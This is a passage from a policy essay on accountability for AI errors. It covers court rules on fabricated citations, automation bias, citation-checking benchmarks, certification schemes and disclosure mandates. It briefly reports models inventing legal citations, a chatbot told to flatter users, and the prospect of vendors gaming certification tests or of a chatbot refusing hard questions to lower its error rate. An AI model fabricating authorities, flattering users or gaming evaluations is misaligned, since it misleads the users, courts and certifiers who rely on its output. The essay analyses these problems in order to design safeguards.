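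Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone who signs a filing would represent that they have "verified its accuracy", including that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The words "after reasonable inquiry" qualify the draft's other main requirement, that the filing is not groundless, but not this one. A lawyer who checks carefully but misses one invented case would therefore still have made a false representation, which brings the rule close to strict liability. The draft softens this by requiring proportionate sanctions. Before striking a filing or dismissing a case, a judge would have to try a lesser sanction or explain why one would not be enough.

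An official comment adds that the Texas rule does not cover disputes about how to interpret a real case. That exclusion is sensible, but courts will have to decide when a bad reading of a case becomes a fabricated holding. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but its list of orders for the year shows no final approval through early November.

The Florida Supreme Court has already adopted a similar rule, which requires signers to represent that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". When the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals adopted its own rule, its presiding judge remarked in the *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* that a lawyer's signature already certified this. That is largely right for lawyers, but explicit wording matters more to people without a lawyer, who may never have heard of the older duty. It also gives judges a ground for sanctions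 that doesn't depend on what inquiry was reasonable.

### Why people sign without checking

Lawyers who file invented citations often tell the court they had no time to check, as Liu and colleagues found in several cases. The person who signs may also be the last to see the document. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but sanctioned only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him was humane, but it weakens the incentive for local lawyers to refuse to sign filings they have not had time to read.

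Small firms have the fewest people to share the work. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, examined 114 cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that about 90% of the firms were solo practices or small. Such firms also handle a large share of ordinary litigation, so this does not prove that their lawyers are less careful.

Lawyers also trust tools too much, especially those with a familiar brand. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes how invented authorities reached eight filings by outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who used the AI platform believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations itself, but it did not check them. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw's publisher, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from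 trusted legal companies.

Psychologists call this over-trust automation bias, and medical experiments have measured it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. The study was small, and its suggestions were wrong more often than a good tool's would be, but it shows that expertise only partly protects against bad advice. A duty to verify relies on the professional judging independently, so one precaution is to have the professional record a view before seeing the AI's suggestion.

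A long run of correct answers can have the same effect. Restrepo and colleagues suggest that a lawyer who finds the first paragraphs of a draft accurate may relax just before the first fabrication. Their physics-based explanation for why a model would start fabricating at that point is speculative, but even if it is wrong, a lawyer who checks only part of a draft should pick citations at random or by importance instead of starting at the top.

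### Litigants with no licence to lose

Self-represented litigants have the same duty as lawyers not to mislead the court, but they have no professional training and no licence that a bar could suspend. Many do not know that AI invents cases. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that the share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before generative AI to 16.9% after it. In the case categories it examined more closely, it classified a net 13.9% of the newer complaints as AI-assisted, and these contained more citations than the rest.

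Courts rarely fine people who represent themselves. Of the 50 newest entries in the early May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 28 concerned self-represented litigants. None of those 28 lists a monetary penalty, while nine of the 18 entries for lawyers do. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 self-represented Americans who had been ordered to pay since 2023, one of them more than $66,000. Charlotin told the outlet that many of them were also vexatious litigants, people who repeatedly bring baseless claims, so AI errors were only one reason for the penalty.

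Heavier fines would probably do little for people who are unaware of the problem or unable to pay, and Liu and colleagues warn that fear of sanctions could drive people who cannot afford a lawyer to give up a useful tool. Judges have found cheaper alternatives to fines. In January 2026, a federal court in Montana ordered a litigant to file a hard copy of the source for every authority he cited. This returns the work of verifying a citation to the person who relies on it, and a litigant who cannot find a copy learns that the case may not exist. The requirement works only where people can get the text of a decision for free.

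### Software that checks citations

Automated checking could help with both the lack of time and the lack of access. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs written before ChatGPT, added some AI-written descriptions of cases, and gave models tools to search for the cited cases. They measured recall, the share of errors a model found, and precision, the share of its flags that were correct. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of only 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two:

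F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 55.0%

Anthropic's Opus 4.8, running in the company's Claude Code software, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 68.8%. Neither model is among today's strongest.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong and GPT-5 raised about 1.5 false alarms for each error it found. If only one citation in 40 were wrong and the models flagged correct citations as often as they did in the test, GPT-5 would raise roughly 18 false alarms for each error it found, and Opus 4.8 about four. A user who has checked a dozen flagged citations in a row and found them all correct may start to ignore the flags.

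Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on who uses the software. For a lawyer about to file, a false alarm means one extra lookup, so catching most of the false citations is worth a lot of wasted effort. A judge who treated a flag as proof could accuse an honest lawyer of inventing a case. That danger is greatest for obscure decisions missing from free databases. The test included 132 correct citations that returned no result in the free archive CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A clerk should therefore treat a flag only as a reason to look further, ideally in a commercial database.

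Missed errors matter too, because a clean report can encourage a lawyer not to read the cases. GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings. It found only 52.8% of wrong page references, largely because free archives often lack page numbers. More than a third of its misses in the categories examined came from reaching its 30-step limit, which courts or firms could fix by paying for more steps. The excerpts were also short, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000 citations. A checker that loses track of a few paragraphs will do worse on a brief that long.

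Combining models reduces some errors. Demir accepted an answer about which holding a case supports only when a language model and a cheaper decision model agreed, and sent the rest to a person. This halved wrong citations compared with using the language model alone, but led to some needless reviews. A law firm could set up such a check cheaply, but someone would still have to do the reviews and sign the result.

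### Doctors, AI and jurors

In medicine, a licensed person also answers for the output, but no opponent reads every diagnosis, and a patient may never learn of a mistake. Any penalty usually comes from a malpractice suit, in which American jurors decide whether the doctor acted reasonably. Experiments suggest that their verdicts depend on what the AI recommended.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting it. When it recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Doctors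 who follow the AI may therefore face less legal risk than many of them expect.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite mistake, an overlooked illness, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% sided with the patient. Telling participants how often the AI's alarms were false lowered that share to about 49%.

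The participants were members of the public who read short summaries, without lawyers' arguments or a jury's discussion, so real verdicts may differ. But radiologists who expect jurors to react this way have a reason to accept the AI's alarms even when they think the alarms are wrong. This leads to needless scans and removes the independent judgment that the duty to verify was meant to secure. A hospital that measures its tool's false-alarm rate could give its radiologists evidence to defend a reasonable decision to overrule the tool.

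## Certifying the tool or the firm that runs it

Under a duty to verify, each user must work out alone how far to trust a tool. With certification, an outside body does part of that work by testing once for many users. Certification is most useful to buyers who cannot judge quality themselves, such as the example firm's customers.

A certifier can examine the tool, the person who operates it or the firm that deploys it. In the example, the certifier could examine the chatbot, the employee who checks its answers or the firm's system for finding and correcting errors. In each case the certifier sets a standard, tests against it, retests after changes and withdraws the certificate if the standard is no longer met.

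| Step | The tool | The person | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a standard | Fewer than 1% of answers about parts are wrong | Catches at least 80% of errors | Checks a random sample of answers every month and corrects what it finds |
| Test | Check answers to a random sample of real questions | Mix planted errors into a normal day's work | Visit unannounced and read the records |
| Test again | After every model update | Every year, and when the tool changes | Every year, and after a change of supplier |
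| Withdraw | The new version fails | The catch rate falls below 80% | The firm stops sampling or hides results |

Certifying a tool cannot replace certifying the firm that runs it, or vice versa. For example, a chatbot that passes its test will still give wrong answers if the firm connects it to an outdated manual.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a certifier wants to confirm that the chatbot gets fewer than 1% of its answers wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen answers would be 0.99ⁿ. The certifier picks n so that this chance is at most 5%:

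0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To support a claimed error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, a certifier needs 299 answers without an error. If one answer is wrong, the certifier needs 473 in total. A claimed rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 error-free answers. These figures assume that the checker notices every error. A checker who misses a fifth of errors needs 373 apparently correct answers to support the 1% claim.

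Checking 299 answers at $3 each costs about $900, but a test this small fails many good tools. A chatbot with an error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing. If the certifier checks 2,000 answers for $6,000 and allows up to 12 errors, the same chatbot passes about 79% of the time. The certifier also has to count failed attempts. A tool with an error rate of exactly 1% passes the 299-answer test one time in 20, so its vendor has a 40% chance of getting a certificate if it can try ten times with new questions.

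After a model update, the certifier has to start the count again, because the 299 answers came from the old version. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 invented citations about five times as often as an earlier release of GPT-4o, so a certificate for the older model would have misled anyone who used the newer one. Where answers are short, such as a pressure setting, the certifier can save money by asking the new version the same questions and checking just the answers that changed, provided the vendor doesn't know the questions.

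### Mammography clinics

The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires every American clinic that takes breast X-rays to obtain accreditation every three years and pass an inspection every year. The inspection tests the equipment by having the clinic X-ray a plastic block containing 16 objects that imitate fibres, groups of calcium specks and tumours. The image must show at least four fibres, three groups of specks and three tumours.

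The share of clinics failing this test fell from 11% in 1992 to 2% by 1995, according to *Mammography Services* (1997), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Of the X-ray units submitted to the main accrediting body in the first months, 35% failed at first, and almost all of those passed after clinics improved their procedures. The share of clinics with no violations at inspection rose from about 30% to 55% in two years. Some clinics closed, but 92% of those were within five miles of one that stayed open.

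The law does not account for all of the improvement, because images were already getting better under a voluntary scheme. Scoring was also inconsistent enough that GAO recommended more training for the inspectors. More importantly, the law set qualifications for the doctors who read the images but no standard of accuracy, although studies had shown that radiologists often disagree about the same X-ray. GAO could not determine whether doctors had begun to find more cancers. Eight years later, the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) still treated the effect on women's health as an open question. A certifier of legal AI could make the same mistake by testing whether a system retrieves the right statute but not whether it applies the statute correctly.

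### Laboratories that know which samples are tests

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require American medical laboratories that perform complex analyses to be tested on their actual results. An outside provider sends them samples, and for most substances there are three rounds a year with five samples each. A laboratory passes a round if it gets at least four right. The test identifies only very poor laboratories. One that gets 10% of samples wrong passes a round 92% of the time, and one that gets 20% wrong passes 74% of the time.

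The samples are blind in that the laboratory doesn't know the correct results, but it does know that they are tests. Before 1988, some laboratories analysed them several times, gave them to their best analyst or compared results with other laboratories, according to *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008). CLIA banned these practices, but the samples still arrive in unusual containers with different labels.

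For *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues sent up to 42 certified laboratories the same blood samples twice, once openly as tests and once disguised as samples from patients. The laboratories got 4.5% of the open samples wrong and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase, 7 of 22 laboratories passed the open test but would have failed the disguised one. The researchers considered most of the differences too small to matter to patients, but they recommended occasional disguised tests as a deterrent.

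Open testing still has some value. Peterson and colleagues describe research in which half of the investigations into repeated failures found and fixed a technical problem, which should help patients too. Failure rates have also fallen with experience, but no study has clearly shown that testing reduces errors on patients' samples. Some of the decline may come from weak laboratories leaving the programme. Westgard (2008) notes in *The Quality of Proficiency Testing* that about 81% of American laboratories perform only simple analyses that the law exempts from testing. A laboratory that keeps failing can move into that group. From 1999 to 2003, failure rates fell overall but rose from 4.1% to 6.8% among laboratories inspected by the body that covers most hospitals.

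Enforcement was also weak. GAO's *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006) found that most inspectors announced their visits and that the regulator rarely imposed sanctions, even on laboratories with the same serious fault at consecutive inspections. The list of substances that required testing dated from 1992, and the revised list took effect only in January 2025, according to WSLH Proficiency Testing's *Important CLIA Changes to Proficiency Testing Requirements*. An AI standard revised that slowly would be of little use.

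Disguised testing is practical when the certifier or the firm's own managers can imitate ordinary work. Houston's forensic laboratory slips made-up cases into the work of six of its sections, including toxicology and fingerprints, in addition to the open tests it needs for accreditation. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the laboratory's staff first studied how real evidence arrives so that they could imitate it. A customer's question to a chatbot is much easier to imitate.

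### Approved breath testers and bad results

Police breath testers had official approval and a reputation for precision to the third decimal place. The New York Times' *These machines can put you in jail. Don’t trust them* (2019) found that they were often unreliable, with some giving readings 40% too high. In the 12 months before publication, judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey threw out more than 30,000 results, which the newspaper attributed largely to human error and lax oversight.

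New Jersey's Supreme Court had approved the Alcotest, the state's breath-testing device, after a proceeding on its reliability. The court assumed that the police would calibrate each machine properly, but one officer skipped a required temperature check. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the court ruled that more than 20,000 results were inadmissible. In Massachusetts, the state office responsible for the machines withheld records of failed calibrations from defendants. The state's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023) that about 27,000 people could rely on a presumption of serious government misconduct. The Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update* explains that defendants who want to overturn a guilty plea must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known about the misconduct.

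In both states, approving the device did little to control the organisation that maintained it. Outsiders also had trouble checking the device. New Jersey's contract with the manufacturer barred the state from reverse-engineering the Alcotest, according to Seton Hall Law's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*. Irish defendants, by contrast, can apply for a full inspection of the machine used on them, under a ruling the High Court upheld in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Drink-driving defendants’ right to question breathalyser evidence upheld* (2026). A public body that buys an AI tool should insist on a right to test it and to give the results to anyone the tool affects.

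### Licensing people

A licence is the strictest form of personal certification, because nobody may do the work without one. The White House's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) reviewed the American research and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies but with better quality in only 2 of 12.

*Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient rules for dentists. Recruits from the strict states did not have healthier teeth, although dental work cost more there. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) studied states that let nurse practitioners work more independently of doctors. The price of a child's check-up fell by 3% to 16% in those states, with no change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

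One exception comes from *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020), which found that early twentieth-century American laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Many midwives then had no formal training, so even a basic requirement could prevent dangerous practice. The later studies mostly compare strict rules with slightly looser ones, so they provide little evidence about the effects of having no rules at all.

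A general licence to use AI would probably resemble the dentists' rules more than the midwives'. It would test what people knew when they qualified, although the tools change every few months, and it would exclude competent users who hadn't paid for the course. A short, repeated test of whether a reviewer catches planted errors would measure the skill that matters. Lawyers and doctors already have licences and personal duties, so this test could be part of their continuing education.

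### AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI by mid-2025, most of them for reading medical images. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA expects technical evidence, such as accuracy on stored images, but usually doesn't expect a trial in which doctors use the device on patients.

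*Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 2024) found no published clinical validation for about 43% of the 521 devices it examined. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised devices had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

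This does not prove that clinical testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products have more users to notice a fault. A recall can also be a software correction that leaves the device in use. But the early timing of the recalls suggests that many faults were detectable before the devices went on sale. The recall count probably understates the problem, since a doctor who misses a tumour because the software missed it may never report a software fault.

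A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new clearance to change a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A developer that regularly retrains its software would therefore have to keep applying or stop improving the device. To address this, Congress in 2022 allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes each change the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test the change, the results required to pass, and what could go wrong. If an update stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without applying again.

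The FDA is then approving a method of retesting as well as a product. This is a sensible way to deal with the count restarting after each update, provided that each update is tested on new cases. It works best for a narrow device whose manufacturer controls the model. A firm that builds a product on another company's general-purpose model cannot plan for changes that company makes without telling it, so it needs a contract that lets it stay on the tested version until it has tested the next one.

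### AIUC-1 and licensed verifiers

Outside medicine, most certification of AI is voluntary. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that works with insurers, published a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. It covers AI agents and the firms that offer them in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An accredited auditor checks the firm's controls, and testers try to make the agent fail. A certificate lasts a year. The standard requires safeguards against hallucinations and a test for them by outside experts at least every three months. It sets no maximum error rate, so buyers have reason to ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

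Frequent testing makes sense for agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, write that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, by the time a one-year certificate expires, customers could be giving an agent tasks eight times as long as those it was tested on. The paper calls for detailed standards for agents and accreditation of auditors, modeled on Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address electrical hazards. Trout works for AIUC, which stands to gain if its standard succeeds. The precedent is still a good one, because insurers who pay for fire damage want strict tests. That incentive weakens if the body that sets the standard earns a fee for each customer and somebody else pays the claims.

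Governments could also decide who is allowed to certify. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that they license independent verification organisations and speed up work on the standards those organisations would apply. Its main reason is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. In most versions of this idea, the government sets the outcomes it wants and private verifiers compete to design the tests. A California bill, SB 813, proposed such bodies in 2025 and would have given the developers they certified some protection in injury lawsuits, but it did not become law that year.

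Private verifiers can hire specialists and can revise their tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But a developer choosing among competing verifiers has reason to pick the most lenient one, especially if the certificate protects it from lawsuits. Legal protection for certified developers would be premature unless the government retested some certified tools itself and revoked the licences of verifiers whose results it could not reproduce.

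### Garfield, an AI law firm

In 2025 the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm it had approved to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Approval took eight months, the Law Gazette reported.

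The SRA certified the firm, not the model, and its conditions limit the harm from errors. The system may not propose case law, which removes the task most likely to produce invented citations. It takes each step only after the client approves. Named solicitors are responsible for every output and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must have insurance. The SRA also sought assurance about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Oversight of claims was closer in the period after launch.

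The ban on case law does little harm here, because a claim for an unpaid invoice seldom depends on precedent, but it would be a serious handicap in an appeal. The client's approval is a good check on facts, such as the amount owed and the date of the invoice, but a weak one on law, because clients who need Garfield are less likely to spot a legal mistake. Catching legal errors therefore falls mainly to the solicitors and the firm's monitoring. Garfield also relies less on the language model by combining it with an expert system that follows fixed rules, as its co-founder Philip Young explains in the International Bar Association's *Future of law*.

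The announced conditions do not set a maximum error rate or require the firm to publish its error rate. The SRA could add both requirements without changing the model, by having the firm check 300 randomly chosen documents after each update and report the result. The results would also help the SRA compare Garfield with later entrants such as LawFairy, another AI-enabled firm, which the SRA says it authorised in the same way as any other law firm.

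### Signs that a certificate is failing

Vendors can prepare for a test they recognise. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI vendor could also get a misleadingly good result, perhaps unintentionally, by training on published test questions. A certifier can check for this by opening an ordinary customer account, asking new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the error rate with the official one. If the gap is like the one between open and disguised blood samples, the official result is no guide to normal use.

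Certifiers may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less. An AI regulator could copy the scheme at little cost and watch for the same warning sign, a cluster of scores that barely pass.

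The easiest failure to detect is a certificate that stays valid after its holder has switched to a different version of the model. A certificate should name the model version, the instructions and documents the firm gave it, the tasks in the test and the date. The certifier can then ask each holder every month which version it is running. If many holders keep their certificates after switching, buyers are relying on tests of versions those holders no longer run.

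## Requiring people to be told

A certificate or an error rate helps only the people who learn about it. A disclosure rule can require a firm to reveal that it used AI, how often the tool errs, what the tool's tests covered, or who is responsible for the answer. Different people can act on each fact.

| What the firm discloses | Who can act on it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| That it used AI | An opposing lawyer, an editor or anyone else who checks work before relying on it | Check this output more closely than others |
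| How often the tool errs | Business customers, insurers, regulators | Compare tools, set a price or require a precaution |
| What the tests covered | Certifiers, expert buyers, journalists | Find uses that nobody tested, and test them |
| Who is responsible | A customer who lost money, a court | Ask for a refund, complain or sue |

Most of these disclosures would be of little use to the customer who asked the example firm's chatbot about her water heater. She could know that AI wrote the pressure setting and that 2% of all answers are wrong, and still not know whether the setting is right. A name and a phone number would help her after the heater had failed.

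A disclosure protects people only if they see it, understand it and can act on it. It reduces the number of errors only if the firm also changes what it does. Legislators can test a proposed mandate against these four conditions before passing it.

### Restaurant grades, surgeons and advisers

Restaurant hygiene grades seem to meet all four conditions. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards that show a restaurant's inspection result as a letter in its window, where diners can read it and decide to eat elsewhere. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, diners began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. For years this was the standard example of successful disclosure.

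Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the illness figures with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness there was going to fall anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop. The reanalysis leaves open whether kitchens became cleaner, but it removes the best evidence that the cards kept people out of hospital.

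In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjustment was imperfect, so surgeons could improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients. In a Pennsylvania survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on such patients. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere. They found that the reports helped match patients to suitable hospitals, but on balance raised spending and worsened health, especially among sicker patients. A firm required to publish its chatbot's error rate could likewise lower it by having the chatbot refuse difficult questions, so a mandate should cover the refusal rate too.

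Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They suggested about $20 on average when they did not have to reveal this and about $24 when they did, apparently because they expected participants to discount the advice or felt that a warning had made exaggeration fair. Participants did discount it, but by too little, and their guesses were less accurate than without the disclosure.

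The parallel with advisers who have conflicts of interest is loose, because a firm gains nothing when its chatbot gives a wrong pressure setting. But a manager who has put up a warning may feel less need to pay for checking. The effect can reverse when the discloser can remove the problem. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest refused it more often if they would have to disclose it. By that logic, a disclosure mandate should cover problems a firm can fix, such as a topic its tool handles badly.

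### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also post the results and notify candidates. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. The ratio doesn't measure how often the tool rejects good candidates, so a tool that picked people at random would score close to a perfect 1.

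*Null Compliance* (2024) had 155 students pose as job seekers in autumn 2023 and spend up to 30 minutes on each employer's website. It found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or outweighs human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has nothing to disclose. The study drew on employers that hire graduates of one university and was done only a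 few months after the law took effect, so the share may differ elsewhere and may have risen since.

The audits that employers did post were suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help a rejected candidate sue under federal law, so employers may see the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day as the smaller risk.

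Job seekers could do little even with the reports they found. None of the 13 distinct reports explained its figures well enough to guide a decision. Employers usually don't have to offer another way to apply, so a candidate's only sure way to avoid the tool is to give up on the job.

Enforcement depended on complaints from these same candidates. The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Of the test calls the staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency.

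The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, has a larger budget and more technical staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list the hiring tools and chatbots they use. Better enforcement will help against employers the law plainly covers, but it will not by itself settle which others it covers. The city could require every employer that scores candidates with software to file a short statement saying whether the law applies and why, which inspectors could then check.

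### What labels do to belief

A label that says "made with AI" is the simplest AI disclosure, and researchers have tested it more than any other. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income. Half saw the same article with an added line at the end saying ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, though no less likely to support it. The label had less effect on readers who had first seen a short explanation of generative AI.

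That effect is small, and it is hard to say whether it is good. A label like this can help readers judge accuracy only where AI text is wrong more often than the text around it. If 3% of emails from the example firm's employees contain mistakes and 2% of its chatbot's answers do, labelling the chatbot's answers steers customers towards the less reliable source.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with those images, as intended. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims that came with a labelled image, and more likely to believe false claims that came with a photograph or other human-made picture. People were treating a label about an image's origin as a judgement on whether the claim was true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face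 Evaluation* (2026) reports that when only some items carry a warning about disputed content, the rest gain credibility, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. A scheme that misses many AI outputs could therefore do harm by making those outputs more believable.

Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in all and found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). *Unspectacular Feed* adds that this happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A writer who discloses AI use therefore loses trust even after checking every AI-drafted sentence, and a careless writer can avoid that loss by staying silent, unless someone finds out.

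More specific wording changes what people think of a tool but may not change what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, not human, and this banner had no detectable effect on anything measured. A third read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this harms relationships. The last two groups trusted the chatbot a little less and found it less objective, but they were still about as convinced that they were right as people who saw no label, and no more willing to apologise.

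Flattery may be harder to resist than a factual error, since people like to hear that they were right and can't check a manual to find out whether they were. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether the familiar notice that a chatbot may make mistakes is equally weak, but they did not test it. Their result gives good reason to doubt that a warning protects users just because they say in a survey that they trust the tool less.

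### Declarations in court

Disclosure works better in court than on social media, because an opposing lawyer has a reason to read the declaration and the skill to act on it. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from bans to disclosure requirements. The Northern District of Texas requires the disclosure on a brief's first page. One magistrate judge in Pennsylvania also requires filers to name the tool they used, identify the passages they used it for, and certify that every citation is accurate. In Canada, the Ontario Land Tribunal has required since March 2026 that a document's opening paragraph list the paragraphs containing AI-generated content, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Ontario Land Tribunal* (2026). The list tells the other side where to look.

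Canada's Federal Court introduced its disclosure rule in late 2023 so that the other side could "pay more attention" to citations and evidence, Chief Justice Paul Crampton told Schmitz (2025) in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*. But of almost 28,000 filings in 2024, "only three or four" declared any use of AI, he said in National Magazine's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. At a meeting of immigration lawyers, more than half of those present said they used AI, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). If even a tenth of the 2024 filings involved AI, about one in 700 of those declared it.

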